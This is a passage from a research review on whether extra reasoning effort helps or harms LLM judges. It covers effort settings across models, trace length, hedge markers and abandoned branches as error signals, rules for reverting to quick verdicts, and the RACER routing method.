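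Missing verdicts can raise or lower the measured net effect. The share of unreadable replies from Llama-3.2-1B fell from 6.0% on the short budget to 2.6% on the long one, which could account for up to 3.4 points of its gain. For Qwen3-0.6B the share rose from 1.9% to 4.7%, so its gain may be understated. A readable verdict can also come from a trace that was cut off, because *SLMJury*'s program, as a last resort, takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" appears last in the reply.

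Prompts usually change with the mode, since a quick prompt asks for one word and a reasoning prompt asks for an explanation. The change in prompt can matter more than the reasoning. In the tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, DeepSeek V4 Pro made 23 errors in 1,200 verdicts with the shortest prompt and 76 with the longest.

Researchers can also vary effort by accident. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared ways of checking AI-written clinical notes, but its simpler designs ran without reasoning and its multi-stage pipeline ran with it. A rerun of the two-stage version without reasoning on 38 pairs showed that its advantage did not come from effort. Effort can still change which verdicts a judge gives. In a small pilot, the checker without reasoning marked 147 facts as fully present, 3 as absent and none as "partial", the middle label, which it did use at medium effort.

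### Effort settings in frontier judges

None of the late-2026 tests of commercial and large open models shows a loss of overall accuracy like those in *SLMJury*. More effort usually leaves a strong judge's accuracy about the same, and sometimes improves it. Some individual verdicts still change from right to wrong, but about as many change from wrong to right.

Effort labels are hard to compare because each vendor defines its own. Rao and Callison-Burch had three models judge the same 5,003 items at high effort. GPT-5.6 Luna used about 180 reasoning tokens per verdict, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 920 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 1,770. Some models don't offer the setting. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 sets its own amount of reasoning.

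Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested the widest range of models. The table shows each model's errors in 1,800 verdicts at low and default effort.

| Judge | Errors, low effort | Errors, default effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70 | 63 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 56 | 49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 62 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 53 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 38 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65 | 68 |
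| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 105 | 109 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59 | 70 |

Six models made fewer errors at default effort, three made more, and one made the same number. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the biggest loss, at 0.6 points. GLM-5.3 did worse with more effort on the ambiguous items but slightly better overall.

The mix of errors changed more than the total. With more effort, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrongly rejected 43 right answers, up from 29, and accepted 27 wrong ones, down from 30. Qwen 3.8 27B showed the opposite pattern, rejecting 11 right answers, down from 28, and accepting 38 wrong ones, up from 28. A user who cares mainly about one kind of mistake could therefore be worse off with a setting that maintains or improves accuracy.

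Rao and Callison-Burch reran 529 of their original items eight days later without changing any settings, a control that most of these comparisons lack. Luna gave its original verdict on 83.6% of items in the rerun and 83.7% at high effort, so the extra reasoning changed no more verdicts than a plain rerun. For Gemini, agreement with the original run was 97.0% in the rerun and 94.0% at high effort, a small but detectable effect. DeepSeek's rerun matched its original verdicts on only 80.4% of items, while its runs from the same day matched each other on 86% to 87% despite different effort settings. Changes on the providers' side during that week apparently altered more of DeepSeek's verdicts than the effort setting did.

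Across all nine datasets combined, high effort changed each judge's accuracy by at most 0.5 points. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 27 separate comparisons and fell in 15. The only difference that stayed significant after correction for the number of comparisons was a 2.5-point gain for Gemini on learners' essays.

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of judging, show similar reversals. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that agents at higher effort failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort, even when they solved more in total, though it notes that chance alone can cause this.

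On harder judging tasks, the benefit of more reasoning effort depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging*, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 mathematical proofs at two effort settings. Raising its reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens quadrupled the cost and changed ten decisions, but agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84%. On a different sample, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) found a clear gain for an evaluator that checked answers to multi-step questions. Its disagreement with human labels fell from 2.1% at low effort to 0.9% at high effort.

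More effort can also make a judge more consistent. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges regraded identical answers, and the standard deviation of Luna's scores fell from 0.080 at low effort to 0.038 at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 0.038 to 0.026. Their average scores barely changed, but that doesn't show whether the individual scores became more accurate.

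The clearest sign of harm in a frontier judge is the drop on the feasibility question in OSWorld-Pro, although the judges that Wang and colleagues tested improved with effort on most other measures. OSWorld-Pro is also unusual in including a setting with no reasoning, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared less reasoning with more, as did Rao and Callison-Burch. *SLMJury* found losses by comparing an immediate verdict with a long trace, but there is little evidence yet on how frontier judges do in that comparison.

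## Reasoning length and hedging as warning signs

Users can check a judge's confidence in its quick verdict before it reasons. Afterwards they can also check the trace, which may contain signs that the reasoning went wrong. Researchers have proposed several such signs, including unusual length, frequent expressions of doubt, self-contradiction, and lines of argument that the model starts and then drops. Some of these do accompany wrong answers, but nearly all the evidence comes from models solving problems rather than judging. It also mostly concerns whether the final answer is wrong, not whether reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

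### Long traces and hard questions

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, sorted models' answers to six mathematics benchmarks by length. Short answers were much more likely to be right, and errors became more common with length, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Answers close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, as we would expect if many were cut off, but the trend also held for finished answers well below the limit. The researchers recommend using length as a practical way to spot failed answers.

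Difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a model writes about 1,000 tokens on an easy question and is right 95% of the time, but writes about 8,000 on a hard one and is right 40% of the time. Across both questions, longer traces are wrong more often. But among the traces for the hard question, the longest may be no more likely to be wrong than the shortest. In that case, length indicates only that the question was hard.

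Reasoning models tend to write more on harder questions. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared how long people took to solve visual puzzles with the length of five reasoning models' traces. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30.

The same problem affects a study whose tasks are closer to judging. In *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), models had to find the best explanation for some evidence, and in many of the tasks they chose it from a list. Within datasets, accuracy was highest for short chains of reasoning and fell as the chains grew. For two of three models, it fell below the accuracy of direct answers. This may reflect the difficulty of the items rather than harmful overthinking, because the long chains probably came mostly from hard items, while the direct-answer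 figure is an average over all items. Direct answers may have been just as poor on the hard ones.

### Comparing traces on the same question

Collecting several traces for each question and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones avoids this problem. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, had two small models answer 150 mathematics problems ten times each. Both models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on that larger model's outputs. They kept the problems on which a model gave both right and wrong answers. On the same problem, wrong answers averaged 5,541 more tokens than right ones for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 more for the 7-billion-parameter model. These gaps are large, given that the 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 11,400 tokens on AIME competition problems and 5,000 on an easier set. Some of the gap may come from replies that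 ran into a token limit, which are both long and wrong.

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the same relationship between length and correctness in 100 answers per question from each of several reasoning models. The gap was widest on AIME. Models without reasoning training showed no stable link between the two.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of models. Ten reasoning models each wrote 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. To remove differences between questions, the researchers subtracted each question's average length and average correctness from the values for its individual traces, then correlated the results. For most models, shorter traces were more often right in both subjects. The link was clearest on hard mathematics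 questions, and on easy ones a few models did better with longer traces.

There is good evidence that a trace that is long *for its question* is more likely to be wrong, at least when reasoning models solve hard problems, but this doesn't hold for every task. Wang also compared traces from six models on the same items. On the visual puzzles, wrong traces were about 30% longer than right ones. On Cortes, a set of relational reasoning questions with two possible answers, right traces were about 36% longer. The released data contain only one trace per model and item, so these comparisons are between models, and each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes. Still, the Cortes result is relevant to judges because a choice between two options is the format closest to a judge's verdict.

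Comparing traces on one question also can't show that length causes the errors, because a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may keep writing. Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to runs on the same question, which would show whether a larger budget helps or hurts.

### Trace length from run to run

The lengths of one model's reasoning traces on the same problem can differ by more than 5,000 tokens. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in the 4-billion-parameter model Nemotron. Its answers to hard problems fell into two groups. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, while those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. These figures combine all the hard problems, so part of the gap may come from differences between problems.

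Accuracy varies between runs too. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated whole benchmarks with 20 random seeds, the standard deviation of a model's score was between 5 and 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 questions.

This makes a single trace hard to interpret. A user who sees 9,000 tokens doesn't know whether that is long for the item. Lee and colleagues handle this by flagging a trace only if it is more than two standard deviations longer than the average for the same problem. That requires running the judge several times, and a user who does so can also see directly whether the verdicts agree.

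A fixed length threshold won't work across models either. Yi and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model to be brief, which cut its average trace on AIME from about 11,400 tokens to 5,300 while its accuracy rose from 37% to 53%. A 9,000-token trace, shorter than average before the training, was far longer than average afterward.

### Counting hedge markers

A long trace contains more of every kind of word, so a raw count of hedge markers (phrases that express doubt) mostly measures length. *Hedge-marker density* divides that count by the length of the trace. For example, ten markers in a 2,000-word trace give a density of 0.5 per 100 words.

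Researchers disagree about which words count as hedges. Wang and colleagues include "perhaps", "maybe", "might" and similar words, and put "wait", "hmm", "however" and "alternatively" in a separate group of "thinking markers". Lee and colleagues count "wait", "hmm" and "actually" as hedges but leave out "perhaps", and treat "alternatively" as a sign that the model is abandoning an approach. Two studies of hedging may therefore count almost entirely different words.

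Wang and colleagues found that, in two distilled reasoning models, both groups of markers were denser in wrong answers than in right answers to the same question. A simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the markers reached F1 scores of 0.75 for one model and 0.86 for the other. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. If "correct" is the positive class, a rule that ignores the markers and calls every answer correct would also score 0.75 when 60% of the answers are correct and 0.86 when 76% are. The classifier may also have trained on other answers to the test questions, in which case it could have learned which questions are hard.

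Lee and colleagues got a different result when they held length roughly constant. They took 32 Nemotron solutions to each of 30 AIME problems and sorted all 960 into five groups by word count. Within each group, both correct and incorrect solutions had about 0.5 hedging markers per 100 words.

Wang controlled for length, item and model together in a regression. On the visual puzzles, the coefficient for a correct answer was −0.435 (p = 0.0007), meaning that right traces had about 0.4 fewer hedge markers per 1,000 characters than wrong ones after these controls. On Cortes, the coefficient was larger in magnitude, at −0.817, but not significant (p = 0.33). Cortes had so few errors that the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.45 to +0.82, which is compatible with a strong link between hedging and errors, no link, or a link in the opposite direction.

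A model can read each trace and decide whether it expresses doubt, instead of counting words. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o did this for 15,282 traces from 15 small models. Among language models, traces that expressed doubt were right 13.9 percentage points less often than the rest. Across eight traces on the same question, the difference in accuracy was +0.6 points for a thinking model, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −9.4 points for the version without thinking. Doubt in a thinking model's trace seems to have signalled mainly that the question was hard.

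| Study | Same question? | Similar length? | Do wrong traces hedge more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Density only | Yes, in both models |
| Lee and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Wang, visual puzzles | Yes, across models | Yes | Yes |
| Wang, Cortes | Yes, across models | Yes | Unclear |
| Nyandwi and colleagues, thinking model | Yes | No | No |

The differences in word lists and tasks are enough to explain the disagreement. They also mean that a hedge count needs testing on each new model or task before anyone relies on it there.

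### Hedges in the final answer

Users often see only the final answer, so it matters whether that answer expresses doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each asked both in full and with a key detail removed. Two authors coded how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the study tests the ordinary wording of answers given after little or no reasoning.

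Wrong answers contained a hedge 24.7% of the time and right answers 11.1% of the time. The difference is real, but 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Removing the key detail raised the error rate from 39% to 52% of attempted answers, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only slightly, from 22% to 27%, which could be chance.

The study uses the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well hedging separates wrong answers from right ones. The AUROC is the probability that the warning sign is stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. A useless sign scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

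Hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56 because most pairs of right and wrong answers tie. Judging only by whether an answer contains a hedge, the wrong answer alone is hedged in about 22% of pairs and the right answer alone in about 8%. In the other 70%, either both answers are hedged or neither is, and counting these ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.57. The probabilities that GPT-6 and Jev gave for their JudgeBench verdicts, discussed earlier, had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.75.

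### Contradictions and repeated calculations

Lee and colleagues also counted phrases such as "which is impossible" and "can't be right", which suggest that a model has contradicted itself. Among traces of similar length, these phrases were moderately more frequent in wrong ones. They were also rare, at fewer than 0.05 per 100 words, so a 2,000-word trace would contain less than one on average. Their presence or absence is therefore weak evidence of whether any single trace is wrong.

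Repeated calculation gave a much stronger signal. The researchers counted the cases where a model derived the same number at least three times. In the shortest fifth of the traces, wrong traces had 14.6 such cases per 100 words and right ones had 4.9. In the next fifth, the figures were 9.9 and 5.2. Wrong traces had 1.5 to 3 times the rate of right ones in every fifth except the longest. But sorting by length doesn't control for differences between problems. Some of the 30 problems may be hard and also involve a lot of repeated arithmetic, which would produce the same gap even if repetition didn't predict errors among traces for the same problem.

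A contradiction can also mean that a model has caught its own mistake. Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron with a method that rewards stretches of reasoning that lead towards a right answer and penalises those that lead away from one. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning of the same type, the new method raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.4%, and contradiction phrases rose from 0.85 to 0.96 per trace. Lee and colleagues interpret the extra contradictions as productive self-checking. On one benchmark, AIME 2025, however, contradictions rose from 0.54 to 0.72 per trace while accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

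One geometry problem shows how the signs can conflict. A model with standard training misread how two circles touch, abandoned eight approaches without correcting the mistake, and ran out of space. Its trace had no contradictions. The model with the new training wrote "That can't be" when a distance came out wrong, found the error in how it had treated the circles, and solved the problem. Its trace had one abandoned approach but four contradictions, so a contradiction count would have flagged the successful trace.

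### Abandoned branches

Feng and colleagues argue that length and rechecking matter mainly because they are correlated with how much work a model puts into lines of reasoning it later drops. To measure this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the steps that belonged to failed attempts, without showing it the correct answers. The *failed-step fraction* is the number of those steps divided by the total number of steps. If a trace has 20 steps and 5 belong to an approach the model gives up, the fraction is 0.25.

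They compared this measure with length and with the *review ratio*, the share of the trace that checks, restates or goes back over earlier work. A lower review ratio usually went with right answers, but the relationship reversed for Claude 3.7 on mathematics. The failed-step fraction predicted correctness in the same direction for all ten models and both subjects. How early the first failed attempt came made little or no difference.

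The researchers then used each measure to choose one answer out of 64 for every problem. On AIME 2025, choosing the answer with the lowest failed-step fraction improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random choice, generally more than choosing by length or review ratio did. This confirms only that the measure predicts correctness, though the researchers describe it as causal evidence. Choosing neatly formatted answers would also raise accuracy if neat answers tended to be right, even though reformatting a wrong answer wouldn't correct it.

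Their second experiment is a proper test of cause. They took 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. In other versions they removed the branch before continuing, or replaced it with a short summary. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

| Model | Branch | Kept | Summarised | Removed |
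|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Removing the branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 points. A failed attempt evidently keeps influencing a model after the model abandons it. The result is also direct evidence that a stretch of reasoning can lower the chance of a right answer. However, the researchers selected only traces that led to wrong answers, and abandoned branches may do less damage in traces that lead to right ones.

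This sign has the best support of those discussed here. It also takes the most compute to check, because another model has to read and map the whole trace.

### Which behaviours go with success

Nyandwi and colleagues looked for several other behaviours in their traces. For each, they calculated *behavioral lift*, the accuracy of traces that show the behaviour minus the accuracy of those that don't. The table gives the lift in percentage points, first across all the language models' traces and then for traces on the same question from thinking and non-thinking versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

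| Behaviour | All questions together | Same question, thinking | Same question, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Corrects an earlier step | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Considers alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expresses doubt | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Traces that GPT-4o labelled as showing well-matched confidence were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled them, and a model's confidence is easy to call justified once you know the model was right. GPT-4o rarely gave this label to lucky guesses, which suggests that it did more than check the answer, but it also decided which answers were lucky guesses. A user who doesn't know the answer couldn't apply the label in the same way.

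Self-correction was associated with right answers here, whereas Feng and colleagues found that more review was usually associated with wrong ones. The two measures differ because review includes rereading and rechecking that change nothing, while self-correction requires a revision. Because GPT-4o had the correct answer, it may also have been more likely to label a change a "correction" when it led to the right result.

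Self-correction is not in itself a bad sign. Among traces that contained at least one reasoning failure, those with self-correction were right 39 points more often. A warning system that flagged every trace containing "wait" and a revised step would catch many successful repairs.

### Why a judge's trace is different

None of these studies tests reasoning traces in which a model judges another model's answers, so they don't show whether the warning signs apply to judging. There are good reasons to doubt that they do.

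Hedging words in a judge's reasoning do not always show that the judge is unsure, because the judge is also describing two answers. If answer A contains the phrase "perhaps converges" and the judge quotes it, a hedge counter will attribute A's doubt to the judge. Words such as "however" and "alternatively" are also natural when comparing two answers. And when a judge writes that a result "can't be right", it may have found the error that decides the comparison.

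Repeated calculation has a similar problem as a warning sign. A careful judge may derive a number itself, then find it in both answer A and answer B, so the number appears three times even though the judge isn't confused. A judge may also follow answer B's argument for ten steps, find that it fails, and return to answer A. A diagram of the trace could show those ten steps as an abandoned branch, even though rejecting a bad argument is the judge's job.

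The length of a judge's reasoning also depends on the answers being compared. Two long proofs need more discussion than two short replies, and answers that disagree at every step need more than answers that differ only at the end. Comparing repeated runs on the same pair would remove this problem and cancel out most of the hedges quoted from the answers, because the judge reads the same two answers each time.

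Many judges' traces are also too short for hedge counts to be useful. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna used about 180 reasoning tokens per verdict. Lee and colleagues measured half a hedge marker per 100 words in Nemotron. At that rate, a 180-token trace would contain less than one marker on average, and whether a particular trace had none or two would be mostly luck.

Reasoning length and hedging could still help identify wrong verdicts. A judge that keeps returning to the same comparison may well be stuck, just as a solver is when it keeps redoing the same sum. To test this, researchers would need to run a judge several times on each pair of answers, separate its comments on the answers from its comments on its own verdict, and check whether the signs differ between right and wrong verdicts on the same pair.

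### A wrong verdict or a broken one

Even a sign that reliably picked out wrong verdicts might not identify harmful overthinking, because the quick verdict may already have been wrong.

A signal that predicts which verdicts are wrong may not show which ones reasoning broke. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. On 80 easy items, its quick and reasoned verdicts are all right, and its traces are short. On the other 20, its traces are long, and reasoning fixes ten verdicts and breaks ten. Trace length then predicts wrong reasoned verdicts with an AUROC of 0.94. But the fixed verdicts have long traces too, so the AUROC for telling broken verdicts from fixed ones is 0.5, no better than chance.

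Most of the signs in this section could fail to distinguish a judge that is correcting a mistake from one that is abandoning a right answer. Either judge may revise a step, express doubt and drop a line of argument. The failed-step fraction doesn't depend on whether the abandoned branch was mistaken. If a judge correctly concludes that A is better, then drops the idea and picks B, the correct reasoning counts as the failed branch.

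Lee and colleagues describe *answer drift*, the closest thing in these studies to a broken verdict. They search each trace for points where the model commits to an answer, for example by writing "the answer is 279". A trace drifts if the model commits to the right answer at some point but doesn't end on it. In the two examples they print, the untrained Nemotron reached the right answer several times, kept rechecking it, and hit the token limit without a final answer. The model failed to stop rather than switching to a wrong answer, and a judge with a strict output format might have given the right verdict.

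Like Caldarella and colleagues' measure, drift starts from an answer partway through the trace, not from a quick verdict. More importantly, detecting drift requires the answer key, because without it a user can see that the model changed its answer but not whether the change was an improvement.

The cleanest test for a judge would therefore use only the items on which its quick and reasoned verdicts differ. When the judge is choosing between two answers, exactly one of those verdicts is right. For Wu and colleagues' larger judge on JudgeBench, always trusting the reasoned verdict would be right on about 60% of such items, whichever of their totals is used. A warning sign in the trace would help against overthinking only if using it to choose between the verdicts were right more often than that, however well the sign predicted errors on the whole benchmark.

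## Deciding when to distrust a reasoned verdict

A user who lets a judge reason can nearly always get its quick verdict too, since that takes a fraction of a second. The user can then ask whether the quick verdict is more likely to be right than the reasoned one.

Reverting from the reasoned verdict to the quick one can raise or lower accuracy only where the two disagree. When the judge chooses between two answers or marks one answer right or wrong, exactly one of two differing verdicts is correct, but both can be wrong if the judge gives graded scores or may declare a tie.

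The outcome counts for the larger judge that Wu and colleagues trained, given in the opening section, produce these figures:

| | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, as a share of all items | 44% | 18% | 16% |
| Quick verdict right when they disagree | 41% | 37% | 26% |
| Reasoned verdict right when they disagree | 59% | 63% | 74% |
| Either verdict right when they agree | 83% | 99% | 91% |
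| Fixed verdicts for each broken one | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Reverting to the verdict given without reasoning whenever the two verdicts disagree would be the same as never reasoning, and would lower this judge's score by 4.5 to 7.8 points. Disagreement is still a good reason to distrust the reasoned verdict, which is much less reliable in those cases than when the two agree. A user who can send some items to a person or a stronger judge might start with the disagreements. Without that option, the reasoned verdict is still more likely to be right than the other one.

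For other judges, the quick verdict is the better default. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, lost 10.5 points on GSM-Plus in *SLMJury* when it reasoned. Even if reasoning had fixed every wrong quick verdict, the quick verdict would still have been right in about 78% of the cases where the two verdicts disagreed. A user of that judge therefore needs a reason to trust the reasoned verdict over the quick one.

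### When a warning sign justifies reverting

Suppose a detector reads each trace and flags some as suspect, and the user reverts to the quick verdict whenever a flagged verdict disagrees with it. Let *B* be the number of broken verdicts and *F* the number of fixed ones among *N* items. If the detector flags a share *p* of the broken verdicts and a share *q* of the fixed ones, the user recovers *pB* right verdicts and throws away *qF*:

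change in accuracy = (pB − qF) / N

This is positive when p/q > F/B, which means the quick verdict is right on more than half of the flagged disagreements. The ratio p/q is how many times more common the warning sign is in broken verdicts than in fixed ones, and F/B is the number of fixed verdicts per broken one. For the Fast-Slow judge, F/B is about 1.4 on JudgeBench, 1.7 on RewardBench and 2.9 on RM-Bench.

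A hypothetical detector might flag 60% of broken verdicts and 30% of fixed ones, a ratio of 2. On JudgeBench, it would flag about 76 of the 127 broken verdicts and 54 of the 180 fixed ones. Reverting the flagged verdicts would give a net gain of 22 correct verdicts, or 3.2 points of accuracy. On RewardBench, reverting would recover 241 correct verdicts and lose 201, a gain of 0.7 points. On RM-Bench, it would recover 199 and lose 286, lowering accuracy by 1.1 points.

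The detector separates broken from fixed verdicts equally well on all three benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.65. It fails on RM-Bench because reasoning fixes nearly three verdicts there for each one it breaks, so false alarms outnumber correct flags. A user therefore can't judge from a published AUROC whether to act on a detector's flags.

A stricter setting may be safer. If the same detector could be tuned to flag 20% of broken verdicts and 5% of fixed ones, a ratio of 4, it would catch far fewer broken verdicts but raise accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 2.3 points on JudgeBench, 0.8 on RewardBench and 0.2 on RM-Bench.

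The stricter setting is also safer if the counts are wrong. Wu and colleagues report smaller totals elsewhere in the same paper, which imply about 1.6 fixed verdicts per broken one on JudgeBench and 2.6 on RewardBench. With those totals, the 60%-and-30% detector would gain only 1.4 points on JudgeBench and lose 0.5 on RewardBench, while the stricter one would still gain on both.

High confidence in the quick verdict can also be a warning sign. The Fast-Slow results allow a rough test of this. On the smaller totals, the judge had been confident in its quick verdict in about 8% of the cases where reasoning turned a right verdict wrong and 4% of those where it turned a wrong verdict right. That ratio of 1.9 is below the 2.6 needed across the three benchmarks combined, so a user who already has the reasoned verdict has no clear reason to discard it. The shortfall is only about 18 verdicts, though,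 and could be due to chance.

The studies in the previous section don't give *p* and *q* for signs in the trace, such as length or hedging, because they compare right answers with wrong ones in problem solving.

### Choosing before the judge reasons

Reverting can improve accuracy but saves no money, because the judge has already reasoned. A router decides in advance whether to use reasoning. RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), built by Zhang and colleagues, does this without first querying the judge, unlike the confidence-based systems described earlier.

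RACER takes the question and the two answers as input. A separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small four-layer network then turns the three embeddings into a probability of using the reasoning mode. RACER does not receive the judge's quick verdict, confidence or trace, so it can learn which kinds of questions and answers call for reasoning but cannot detect when the judge is unsure about a particular pair.

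To train the router, Zhang and colleagues ran each judge in both modes on 40,000 pairs covering general requests, mathematics and code. They recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router learned to maximise the share of right verdicts while keeping average token use below a chosen limit. The limit is a multiple of the tokens used in non-reasoning mode, including those for its short explanation, so a limit of 3 allows three times as many tokens on average.

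The training procedure enforces the limit by putting a price, λ, on tokens:

objective = accuracy − λ × cost

The penalty on cost rises when the router exceeds its limit and falls towards zero when it stays within it. When both modes reach the same verdict on a training pair, that pair affects only the cost term, which favours the cheaper mode, so the router learns about accuracy only from pairs on which the modes disagree.

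The "robust" part prepares the router for a different mix of items. Zhang and colleagues consider every way of reweighting the training pairs that stays within a set distance of the original mix, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They train the router on the reweighting that gives it the lowest accuracy. If *r* is the router's current chance of reaching the right verdict on a pair, the pair's weight is proportional to:

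exp(−r/τ)

Lowering the setting τ makes the training more pessimistic. At τ = 1, a pair the router is certain to get wrong counts about 2.7 times as much as one it is certain to get right, and at τ = 0.5 it counts 7.4 times as much. When the router checks its budget, a similar formula can give extra weight to pairs that use more of it.

Reweighting can prepare a router for a change in the mix of questions, for example by turning a training set with a little mathematics into one with a lot, but it can't supply a kind of question that the training set lacks. It also gives extra weight to pairs that both modes get wrong, where the choice of mode makes no difference to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure converges to a single router that is best on the training objective, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data.

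### Accuracy gained and cost saved

Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds of reweighting separately, with Qwen3-4B as the judge and a cost limit of 2. They tested every router on OffsetBias, a set of pairs where reasoning costs 4.7 times as much as not reasoning.

Routers trained on pairs where reasoning cost 11.2 times as much as judging without it all stayed within the limit on OffsetBias. Among these, the ones reweighted for accuracy got the most verdicts right. Routers trained on pairs where reasoning cost only 3.4 times as much risked overspending. Reweighting for cost kept them within the limit but made them less accurate than routers without that reweighting. A user therefore has to guess whether new items will cost more or less to judge than the training pairs.

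The main evaluation used JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, none of which supplied training data. RACER outperformed a router that chose reasoning equally often but at random. The researchers turned off the reweighting for cost in this evaluation, so the results don't show how well that protection works.

The paper gives its clearest breakdown of accuracy and cost for a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama judges:

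| | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasoning | 67.32% | 1.00 |
| RACER, limit 2 | 79.37% | 2.05 |
| Random, reasoning as often | 73.01% | 2.44 |
| RACER, limit 3 | 80.87% | 2.89 |
| Random, reasoning as often | 76.06% | 3.15 |
| Always reasoning | 79.93% | 4.12 |

With a limit of 3, RACER used 30% fewer tokens than always reasoning and was 0.9 points more accurate. With a limit of 2, it used half as many tokens as always reasoning and was 0.6 points less accurate. Most of the benefit is therefore the saving in tokens. RACER also used fewer tokens than the random router that reasoned equally often, so it must have tended to pick items with shorter reasoning traces.

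At a limit of 3, RACER beat always reasoning by 0.9 points overall while using reasoning on about 69% of the items, a share implied by the random router's accuracy. On the other 31%, reasoning must therefore have lowered accuracy by about 3 points. At a limit of 2, RACER skipped reasoning on about 55% of the items, and reasoning would have raised accuracy on that larger group by about a point.

That is some evidence that a router using only the text can avoid a net loss from reasoning. But the two Llama judges are separate models with different training, so the loss may come from something other than reasoning. The table also has no margins of error, and the appendix doesn't name the test set used.

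Zhang and colleagues also compared RACER with three existing routers on Qwen3 judges, averaging over the three benchmarks with a limit of 4. RACER beat the most accurate alternative by 0.6 to 1.1 points. The 1.1-point lead was with the 4-billion-parameter judge, where both routers used the same number of tokens. With the other two judges, RACER used 6% and 15% more tokens than that alternative, which may explain part of its lead. Accuracy figures for the same judges differ between the paper's tables, so this comparison doesn't show how far RACER's accuracy was from that of always reasoning.

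Asking the judge whether it needs to reason did not work as well as using a trained router. All three Qwen3 judges answered yes on more than 99% of the pairs, so this method used about as much computation as always reasoning.

### Moving a threshold to a new task

A threshold for reverting may fail on a new task even if the detector works equally well there, because whether reverting helps also depends on how many verdicts reasoning fixes for each one it breaks. If that number is three instead of 1.4, a threshold that used to raise accuracy can lower it.

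The detector's scores may also shift between benchmarks. Wu and colleagues used the same pair of confidence thresholds on every benchmark, and their judge kept its quick verdict on 46.4% of RewardBench items, 35.9% of RM-Bench items and 8.4% of JudgeBench items. Those verdicts were wrong 2.5% of the time on RewardBench and 5.0% on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, 4 of 59 were wrong, but that sample is too small for a useful comparison.

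The shift was larger in question answering. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied a confidence threshold chosen on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, to ARC's school science questions. That threshold accepted 28.8% of the answers, while one chosen on ARC accepted 69.5%. For two models, the MMLU threshold accepted no answers.

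Some scores transfer better to new datasets. *SIEVES* (2026) set a threshold for answers to questions about images and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. The scores remained useful in many settings, but the results don't establish that the threshold would keep errors below a promised rate.

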